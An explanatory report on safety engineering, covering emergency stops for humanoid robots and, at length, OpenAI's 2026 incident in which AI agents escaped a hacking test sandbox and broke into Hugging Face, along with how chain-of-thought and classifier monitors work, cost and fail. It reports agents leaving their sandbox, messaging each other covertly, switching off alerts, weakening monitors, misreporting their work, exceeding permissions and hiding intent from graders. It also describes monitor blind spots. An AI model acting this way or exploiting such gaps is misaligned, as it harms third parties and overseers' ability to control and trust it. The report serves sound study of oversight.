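Emergency stops are harder to design for walking robots. Pressing a button on the robot's body means reaching towards a machine that may be thrashing. A button on the wall or in a supervisor's hand needs a radio link. The robot cannot distinguish a dropped connection from a real emergency, so it has to stop whenever it loses the signal, and each dropped connection causes a false alarm.

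Engineers also have to repeat much of this work when the hardware changes. Figure introduced its next model, the Figure 03, in October 2025, five weeks after dismissing Gruendel. The Figure 02 might have been certified just as the company was retiring it, which would have been a good reason to move the work to the new model. Figure's public reply did not mention this reason, and it would not have justified leaving staff beside the old robots without some other protection.

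### Why a walking robot cannot simply switch off

Machinery standards define three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts it but leaves the power on. ISO accepts only categories 0 and 1 as emergency stops.

A factory arm bolted to the floor can lose power safely because brakes hold its joints. A humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its legs, so it falls if it loses power while standing. The top of a rigid pole as tall as Figure's robots, about 1.7 metres, would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (16 mph) if the pole toppled over. A limp robot would partly fold up and land more slowly, but it could still seriously injure someone, and the person the emergency stop is meant to protect is probably within reach of the robot.

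The alternative is a category 1 stop, in which the robot crouches or sits down before its power goes off. This takes longer and works only if the robot can still balance. If the emergency began with a fault in the balancing software, the crouch may fail. Designers could cut power to the arms at once and have a separate, simpler controller lower the body, but they would have to prove that this controller was also reliable. Proving that the robot's ordinary movements are safe is harder still. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, wrote in 2025 that there was no way to ensure that AI-generated robot movements met the safety standards.

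### Cheaper ways to protect staff

A certified emergency stop for a humanoid was therefore a substantial engineering project, but Figure could have protected its staff in other ways while that work continued.

The cheapest safeguard was to keep people away from the robots, which Gruendel says he asked for. Barriers or tape on the floor would have cost little. The necessary distance depends on how long the robot takes to stop. ISO/TS 15066 assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, so a robot that stops in half a second needs at least 0.8 metres of clearance and one that takes two seconds to crouch needs at least 3.2 metres, plus any distance the robot travels while stopping. Fraunhofer IFF has developed a more elaborate system that projects a visible boundary around a robot and uses cameras to detect anyone who crosses it. Developers can also hang a walking robot from an overhead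 harness during risky tests, so that it can lose power without falling. To log near misses, they need only a spreadsheet and someone to read it.

Distance would also have helped in the refrigerator incident, but an emergency stop button probably would not have, because an arm moving at 5 metres per second travels a metre in a fifth of a second, before a bystander could react. Buttons are more useful when the danger lasts. Fortune (2023), citing a report in The Information based on two unnamed witnesses, describes an engineer at Tesla's Texas factory who began working on three robots in 2021 without realising that one was still on. It pinned him against a surface and drew blood from his back and arm, and he got free after a colleague pressed the emergency stop.

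Barriers are a drawback for a company that wants to show robots working among people. Kalil reports an allegation that executives blocked several safety measures because the measures would have made the robot look less impressive to investors. If the allegation is true, the price of the equipment had little to do with the decision.

### Standards and rival makers

Other companies had this problem too. In Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace*, a conference panellist says that many humanoids, including Tesla's Optimus, had no easy stop and so did not meet the safety standard. Heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* says that humanoids in general had no such mechanism. While Gruendel worked at Figure, the company announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety, which would test how stable its robots were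 and how well they detected people and animals.

That is too sweeping, because Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for its warehouse robot, Digit, in 2025. Agility has also kept Digit in a work area separated from people. The Norwegian-American company 1X took a different approach with Neo, a home robot that weighs about 30 kg and has a soft body. By the formula above, lighter arms and softer surfaces reduce the force of a blow even if every sensor fails. Figure also gave the Figure 03 soft coverings.

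In 2025, ISO began drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must actively balance. The same year, a study group at the engineering association IEEE published a report calling for agreed ways to classify humanoids and measure their stability. Manufacturers need such measurements because a robot that can fall over does not fit rules written for machines that stand still when switched off.

The ISO draft covers industrial robots, but in May 2026 Adcock said Figure would soon also lease robots to households for around $600 a month. Homes have no fenced work areas or trained staff. The pain limits in ISO/TS 15066 came from tests on adults, so they offer little guidance on how hard a robot may bump into a child.

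## OpenAI's unmonitored test runs in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that does tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

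Unlike Figure, OpenAI has published a long record of the alerts it received and how its staff responded, so readers can compare the employees' warning with the company's own account.

### The employees' warning

The New York Times revealed the warning on 29 September 2026, in a story that also ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) and in the Indian newspaper DT Next. The two employees had emailed top executives to say that the monitoring of tests of new models' capabilities was inadequate. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

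Reporters saw the employees' messages, but it is unclear from the story whether they also saw the executives' answer. The story does not name those executives or the models involved. The employees spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to discuss the matter. The Times disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Employees told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved.

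OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. In his published remarks he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with the executives.

Pusateri also said OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws reported by outside researchers, but some of those researchers disagree. In July, the security company Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, said his team's report of a serious ChatGPT flaw languished until he contacted friends at the company. Both cases concern ordinary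 software security, so they support the employees' claims only indirectly, as examples of how OpenAI responded to unwelcome warnings.

OpenAI sometimes accepted delay for the sake of monitoring. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how the company took an internal model offline after it misbehaved and built new safeguards before using it again. An OpenAI employee noted that this slowed the company's own research. In that case, staff had already seen the bad behaviour. The two employees had a harder request to get approved, because they were asking executives to spend time looking for behaviour that nobody had yet shown them.

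### What the monitors covered

OpenAI has described its earlier use of chain-of-thought monitoring in three documents, and the descriptions differ slightly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared on 18 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) followed on 26 August, alongside a technical report. Two of the three documents mention reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

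| Document | What the monitors covered before July | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Post of 18 August | Mainly internal use of the most advanced models, and the reinforcement learning runs that trained such models | Some training and other runs in which models used tools |
| Post of 26 August | Many of those training runs, and a large majority of internal use of coding agents | The evaluations in which the incident happened |
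| Technical report of 26 August | Mainly internal coding | Research work, which received less attention |

In the second post, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors did not run on the evaluations (tests of what a model can do) that led to the breach. The two employees had written about this kind of gap.

The documents differ on whether OpenAI's monitoring focused on training runs. On 18 August OpenAI named them as a main focus. In the technical report, OpenAI described a focus on coding "rather than research workloads", and it uses "research workloads" elsewhere for both training and evaluation. The difference matters because agents had begun leaving messages for one another during training runs in May, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. If monitors covered those runs, they either missed the messages or raised alerts that nobody pursued. If those runs were not covered, the gap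 in monitoring extended well beyond the July evaluations.

OpenAI wanted to know how well the models could hack, so for the tests it switched off the filters that stop its commercial products from helping with hacking. But a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning does not lower the model's score unless someone acts on an alert, so OpenAI could have measured the models' full ability with the monitor running.

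A judgement about risk probably explains the gap better. OpenAI considered internal use and training the most dangerous work because they could combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. The evaluations ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that was supposed to contain the agents' actions. Uber had relied similarly on its safety operators. The extra computing that monitoring requires may also have played a part, since OpenAI now puts the overhead of its expanded monitoring at roughly 20%.

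The rush to release new models explains less than the employees' account might suggest, because an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, had a smaller role. Release deadlines may have affected how OpenAI ran its tests in general, but no published evidence shows that a deadline was the reason these runs were unmonitored.

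### The signals before the breach

OpenAI's security staff received several warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. The table combines dates from the company's post and technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Signal or event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continue |
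| 27 June | A cybersecurity tool flags suspicious network activity, and responders trace it to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal software service, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | Staff take the service offline, cancel the agents' credentials and block the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Hacking evaluations resume |
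| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A cybersecurity tool flags unusual account activity | Staff investigate and begin stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | Investigators connect the agents to the breach | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and starts containing the agents |

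The May sighting came about six and a half weeks before the breach, and the June alert two weeks before. OpenAI has not published the reasoning behind the June decision. A test of hacking ability is likely to set off security tools, so the on-call staff may have thought the alert was a normal side effect. But they had already discovered that agents were passing messages through an internal service, which was not part of the test.

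The staff did act in July, but they treated the problem as a software fault. They repaired the service within about two days and restarted the tests. The agents still tended to look for ways around restrictions, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. Yet one team had seen such messages in May, and responders had found them again in June. The company had the information it needed, but no one with the authority to stop the tests seems to have had all of it. Similarly, one team in Uber's self-driving unit could disable a safety feature without another team knowing.

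OpenAI was also late to discover that its own agents were responsible. The alert that led it to them came three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. By the time OpenAI contained the agents, they had also entered parts of OpenAI's network. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials belonging to the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Monitoring records and controls therefore need protection from the system being monitored, which is not a concern with a car or an airliner.

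In its post of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report of the same day it wrote that they "could have". Metz and Stone quote the report's version in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. "Should" concedes an error of judgement, not just that another outcome was possible. The difference may be accidental, but it could matter in court. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena that week, and other states had asked the company to preserve its documents.

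### Whether the new monitoring would have stopped it

OpenAI says the system it has since installed would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about their actions. One noted in its reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and a second model reading that text would have had a good chance of noticing the attack. OpenAI also ran a separate safeguard from its coding product on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

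However, OpenAI developed the system after it knew what had happened. The company says that, for its review of past runs, it made its monitors better at finding the types of behaviour seen in the incident. If the system now in use includes those improvements, replaying the incident is an easy test, because engineers had already adjusted the detector to that example. The September incident described below is better evidence, because nobody knew in advance what the agent would do.

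OpenAI also gave no false alarm rate with the claim. A monitor that paged staff about every agent would have caught these agents too, but staff who receive many false alarms might well dismiss a real one.

Outside reviewers have not tested the claim. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their assignment excluded its claims, its investigation process, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents in training. Their report therefore cannot show whether the new monitor would have worked, or who should have acted on the May sighting.

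The larger problem is that OpenAI did receive warnings. Paging someone a day before the breach would have helped only if that person had stopped the tests. The June alert gave staff two weeks' warning, far more than the new monitor would have, and they let the run continue.

OpenAI has changed the rule for that decision. Its monitors are supposed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the people on call could apparently leave the run going unless they saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rule they would have had to pause it, because the alert was genuine.

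Pausing within an hour of detection would probably have been quick enough in July. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work against Hugging Face within 13 hours. But stopping the June run would have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had also delayed later tests until it understood the behaviour. In July, staff halted the tests, fixed the fault they had found and restarted two days later.

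### The first pause and its cost

As soon as OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped its most advanced models from doing any research in which they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored this work in stages. By 25 July it had shut down all training and use of the research model that drove the attack, apart from one copy that staff found and stopped four days later.

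OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause began in late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The company put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and the large run was still on hold on 26 August. It moved staff to security and safety work. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not publish a dollar figure.

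The unmonitored tests caused only part of that delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next major model. The company's own safety framework therefore required it to slow Astra's development until the right protections were in place, and would have done so even if no agent had ever reached Hugging Face. Many Astra runs were still waiting for more secure systems on 18 August. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September.

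Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked OpenAI to release details of the attack so that others could study it.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the rule covers all tool use. The rule would have covered the July tests. OpenAI announced it 29 days after linking its agents to the breach, so the employees had been asking for something the company could arrange in weeks. The company worked faster in August than it might have in spring, because much of it was responding to an emergency. Even so, executives had refused to slow the tests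 because they wanted to save time, and the first pause alone lasted two weeks.

The monitors have also been useful for searching old records. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an incident that OpenAI discovered almost eight weeks late. On 18 June an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI found out on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian officials said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and expects the review to take months.

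### The September failure

On 20 September, an agent again gained outside access, this time with the new monitoring in place. OpenAI had given it a search task to complete without using the internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent found a way to contact a public chatbot, asked it a simple question about France and then sent it 18 requests for help with the task.

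The monitor flagged this about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI detected nothing until about eight days after the Hugging Face breach began. The much faster detection supports the company's claim that its new system would have detected the July agents early.

The response was much slower. An automatic shutdown that should have stopped the run did not trigger, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If OpenAI had classed the alert as one of its most severe, its own rule called for a pause within 30 minutes unless staff could show that nothing was wrong.

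Looking back, OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route. Mediafax reports that the monitor had not assigned all of them the expected severity. People had also misread some alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, they assumed it had not connected to the outside service, but it had. A monitor can therefore detect an event and still provide little protection if the alert describes the event poorly or the reader interprets it too charitably.

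OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and paused training again. The second pause was broader than the first and covered training, evaluation and any tool use by its most capable models. The company said its safety case, the written argument for why the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded". The first assumption had failed. The monitor detected this attempt, but the later review showed that the second assumption was only partly true.

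By 23 October, OpenAI was writing in *Securing our frontier model training environment* about resuming its most advanced training. If training restarted around then, the second pause lasted about four weeks, and the two pauses together lasted about six. Better monitoring in June might have prevented the first pause, but not necessarily the second, which followed a weakness in the network controls.

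Ghaffary (2026) reports a different kind of problem in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened its monitoring system and switched off alerts.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek article that cites the Wall Street Journal. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models.

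Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in tests of whether a model behaves as people intend. It was more often dishonest about what it had and had not done. It also went beyond its permissions, starting work without asking the user and sometimes trying to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) also reports that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

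Jain described a trade-off in training between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models and was better at finishing demanding work without help. OpenAI chose not to release the more capable model because it had failed a release gate, a decision that none of the managers at Uber or Boeing made before their companies' accidents.

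OpenAI gave up less by this decision than it might seem, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, and it said more would follow soon. After a summer of bad publicity, releasing a model with known faults also carried an unusually high risk to its reputation.

Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The Hugging Face breach began in internal tests, where that bar did not apply. The September pause stopped research that no customer would have seen, so it is better evidence than the cancelled release that OpenAI had changed how it treated internal work.

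### What rival laboratories disclosed

Within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, Sabin reports. Google had made a similar disclosure by late September, according to DT Next, which adds that all three companies' models carried out the attacks without the companies' knowledge. If so, these companies' monitoring also failed to detect the attacks in time.

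OpenAI has the most known cases, and experts told the Times that its cases were also the most troubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, blamed "very bad security" and sloppy training, though he thought other AI companies were not much better. Joshua Saxe, of the AI security firm Abundant Security, said OpenAI had grown very quickly and had focused more on beating its competitors than on securing its systems.

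The count alone is weak evidence that OpenAI was worse. The company searched millions of records of past runs for misbehaviour and published some of what it found. A laboratory that searched fewer records would report fewer incidents even if its models had behaved just as badly. A fair comparison would require knowing how many runs each company had checked and how thoroughly.

In August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest training run, its rival Anthropic said it did not need to do the same. A laboratory that believes its own safeguards are adequate has little reason to stop when a competitor's safeguards fail, and it gains an advantage while the competitor waits. But Anthropic's models had also hacked outside systems during tests, which weakened the argument that only OpenAI had a problem.

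In September, Anthropic's executives called on AI developers to slow down, and Altman endorsed the proposal. Reporter.gr reported that both companies also promised to limit the pace of their internal development. Such promises are easier to keep if competitors make them too. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would work with Florida and other states on AI policies that apply to the whole industry rather than to a single company.

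## The computing cost of monitoring AI models

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced after the Hugging Face incident has an overhead of roughly 20%. Whether that is a lot depends on what the percentage refers to and how far engineers can reduce it. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of a narrower kind of monitor by a factor of more than 25 in about a year.

### How a staged monitor works

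A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it calculates thousands of internal numbers called activations. In the design OpenAI described in August 2026, activation classifiers check these numbers at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use far more computing. The investigators check the agent's tool use, its reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

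If monitoring indicates that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI gives the monitoring overhead as "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of it, because the model has to attempt tasks before its attempts can be scored. The 20% is a share of inference compute only, a total that excludes the calculations that adjust the model after scoring and its earlier training on a huge body of text.

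The overhead for the whole company is therefore lower than 20%, but outsiders can't tell how much lower. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors. Monitoring would add 6% to the company's other computing if that share were 30%, and 1% if it were 5%. OpenAI also warned that the overhead varies substantially by type of work. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

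### Why a cheap first stage saves so much

Let c₁ be the cost of the first stage, c₂ what the second stage would cost if it read everything, and f the share of activity that the first stage passes on. With both costs expressed as a share of the computing being monitored,

overhead = c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an investigator reading all the activity would add 50% to the computing used. If a classifier that adds 1% reads everything first and passes on a tenth of it to the investigator, the total addition falls to 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 6%. A less selective classifier would save less. If it passed on 60% of the activity, the total would be 31%.

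The drawback is that the investigator never sees what the classifier misses. If the classifier catches 95% of dangerous activity and the investigator recognises 90% of what reaches it, together they catch about 86%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes an expanded, four-layer version with a partial remedy. The company now also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the next layer. In the example above, this would raise the overhead from 6% to about 8%. It would catch fewer than one in twenty of the cases the classifier missed, but it would let OpenAI estimate how often the classifier misses dangerous activity.

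NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that some of OpenAI's most sensitive work now skips the low-compute classifier stage and goes straight to a reviewer built on a language model. This work includes reinforcement learning on the most advanced models and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The article attributes this to the sensitivity of the classifiers, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as much as possible even though this causes more false alarms. A classifier that flagged most of this work would save little computing. OpenAI made its 20% estimate in August, so the figure may not fit the October arrangement.

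### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

Anthropic has published enough detail to show how monitoring can use less computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that stops Anthropic's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. Another model uses these rules to write training examples for two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer token by token and can cut it off partway.

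The two classifiers increased the compute needed for inference by 23.7%. They also raised the share of real traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million. Very few people ask a chatbot about such weapons, so most of these additional refusals were presumably false alarms.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues redesigned the system a year later in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The last column of the table applies their cost comparisons to the original 23.7%. These figures are only a rough guide because they tested the designs on different Claude models.

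| Design | Cost relative to the 2025 design | Approximate overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 23.7% |
| One larger classifier that reads both together | 150% | 36% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for what it flags | 28% | 7% |
| Linear probe first, then a probe and a classifier combined | under 4% | under 1% |

The first change required more computation. A classifier is more accurate when it evaluates the request and the answer together, but Anthropic needed a larger model to process the answers.

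The second change split the monitoring into two stages. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. By the formula above, with the large classifier's compute use set at 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. Staging accounted for less than half of the saving. Switching to a newer model and running it more efficiently had already cut the large classifier's compute use to a third.

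In that arrangement, the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the computation, since it read everything. Reducing the large one's computation further would have saved little, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small one with a linear probe, the simplest kind of activation classifier. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds almost no work. A model with 100 billion parameters performs very roughly 100 billion multiplications per token, whereas a probe that reads 10,000 activations performs 10,000.

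The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that ran alongside the live service. The 2025 figure measured a rise in refusals, so the two are not quite comparable, but the improvement is large. One reason is that a false alarm in the first stage no longer causes a refusal and only sends the conversation to the second stage, which takes a little more computing. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier, and the two detect different signs of harm. When training the probes, the researchers also averaged scores over several neighbouring tokens, so that one misleading token could not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

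Anthropic reduced computation without weakening protection, since the final design was also the hardest to defeat in more than 1,700 hours of human testing. But OpenAI should not expect the same reduction, because Anthropic's classifiers check conversations for a few forbidden subjects, while OpenAI's monitor has to find many kinds of misbehaviour in long records of an agent's work, where each step may look harmless on its own.

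### The monitorability tax

Chain-of-thought monitoring can also increase the computing needed to run the monitored model. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict what a model is doing, such as whether it is cheating on a task. A model's monitorability depends partly on how much of its reasoning it writes down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computing, or the small loss of capability, that a developer accepts to keep a model's reasoning readable.

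The term comes from an experiment on model size. A larger model does more calculation for each token, so it may solve more of a problem in its activations without writing anything down. To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest using about a hundred times as much computing as the smallest, and gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It then ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how long the model thinks before it answers. This let OpenAI compare models of different sizes that scored equally well on standard tests.

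Researchers found that a small model reasoning for a long time could match a large model reasoning briefly, and that the small model's reasoning was easier to monitor. But the small model used more computing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the large model uses 10 units of computing per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while the small one uses 2 units per token and needs 8,000 tokens. The small model then uses 16,000 units instead of 10,000, or 60% more. A developer could instead use the additional 6,000 units to let the large model reason for longer, which would produce a slightly more capable system with less readable reasoning. A developer who chooses the small model gives up that extra capability.

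OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may have affected the results. The medium-sized model also did not fit the trend well. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off may be different on unfamiliar work. The comparison also left out waiting time, which matters when a model writes eight times as many tokens.

There is some doubt about how much the extra computing improves monitoring. In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, a monitor that could read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and answers. But Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports an exception found by METR. In one incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it could not see the reasoning and about 1% when it could. The model's justifications may have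 persuaded the monitor. Newer models' reasoning may also be harder to monitor. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### Grading the reasoning by accident

A developer can also undermine this kind of monitoring by accident. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another language model, scores each attempt at a task. If the grader can read the model's reasoning and gives a low score when the model writes that it plans to cheat, the model can raise its score by not cheating or just by not writing about it. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that models penalized for such reasoning could learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. The monitor would then raise fewer alerts, and the model would appear to have improved.

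In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had been able to read the reasoning of some recent models during training. It had built a tool to detect this mistake and run it on past training runs. The mistake affected 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the attempts for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

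To check for damage, OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference in their scores. The models' monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found monitorability unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Finally, it ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of these exposed more attempts to grading than the training of any released model had, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change.

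Redwood Research's reviewer, who saw an early draft and persuaded OpenAI to add missing information, mostly agreed with the company. The tests removed about 80% of the additional concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

The remaining concern is rare events. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked down only those. That would be about 15 attempts per million (0.1% of 1.5%), too few to show up in average scores, but training runs are so large that the model might still learn to leave such remarks out. The reviewer put the chance that the grading had hidden such warning signs at perhaps 3%. Even then, a monitor would probably notice if the model planned a harmful action, so the greater loss would be evidence about what the model was inclined to do.

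The same risk limits how OpenAI can use its monitor's alerts. When a training attempt sets off the monitor, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data, NDTV Profit reports. Otherwise, the model might learn to avoid the monitor. OpenAI therefore sometimes rewards behaviour that its monitor has flagged, and has to discourage it by other means. However, this approach saves time because training does not have to wait for each investigation to finish.

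### Monitoring coding agents inside OpenAI

Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, summarises OpenAI's March 2026 account of its system for monitoring the coding agents that its employees used. The company chose to monitor these agents because they could reach internal systems and read the code of their own safeguards. Over about five months, the system had reviewed tens of millions of records of the agents' work. It had no first stage that used less computing to screen the records, so GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to its highest reasoning effort, read each one in full, including the agent's reasoning, and assigned a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of the session.

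About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity and went to human reviewers. Many of these came from OpenAI's deliberate tests of the system. No conversation reached the highest level, which SecurityBrief New Zealand describes as covering rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The 1,000 alerts amount to no more than about one per 10,000 records, or seven a day. If each took half an hour to review, all five months of alerts would have taken 500 hours.

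The workload was small partly because OpenAI set a high threshold for human review. OpenAI described working around restrictions, misreporting what the agent had done, and hiding doubts about the result as common, though each occurred in less than 1% of traffic. Even 0.1% of 20 million records would be 20,000 cases, far more than people reviewed. OpenAI still learned from the pattern that one of its own prompts had encouraged an agent to work around a block. Rewriting that prompt and similar ones made the behaviour less frequent.

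The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, and some they had not. But people report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not confidently say how much the monitor missed. In one test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to slip sabotage into OpenAI's code, but the company considered the test unrealistically easy.

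In March OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of the traffic lay outside its monitoring system, mainly from custom or local setups. That now looks optimistic, because METR and Redwood Research tested the system as it stood on 21 July and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover might have gone unreviewed between May and July. When an agent's record grew too long, the agent condensed it, and the monitor did not review those points. The monitor also ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws and is still working on one. METR first announced that all of them were fixed, but corrected this on 29 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that neither METR nor Redwood Research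 had verified the fixes when they published their summary in October.

OpenAI now checks these agents at the end of each turn and whenever they condense their records, and it is moving towards running the monitor more often, at least every 30 minutes. It eventually wants to block dangerous actions before they happen, which would also make the agent wait for the monitor's decision.

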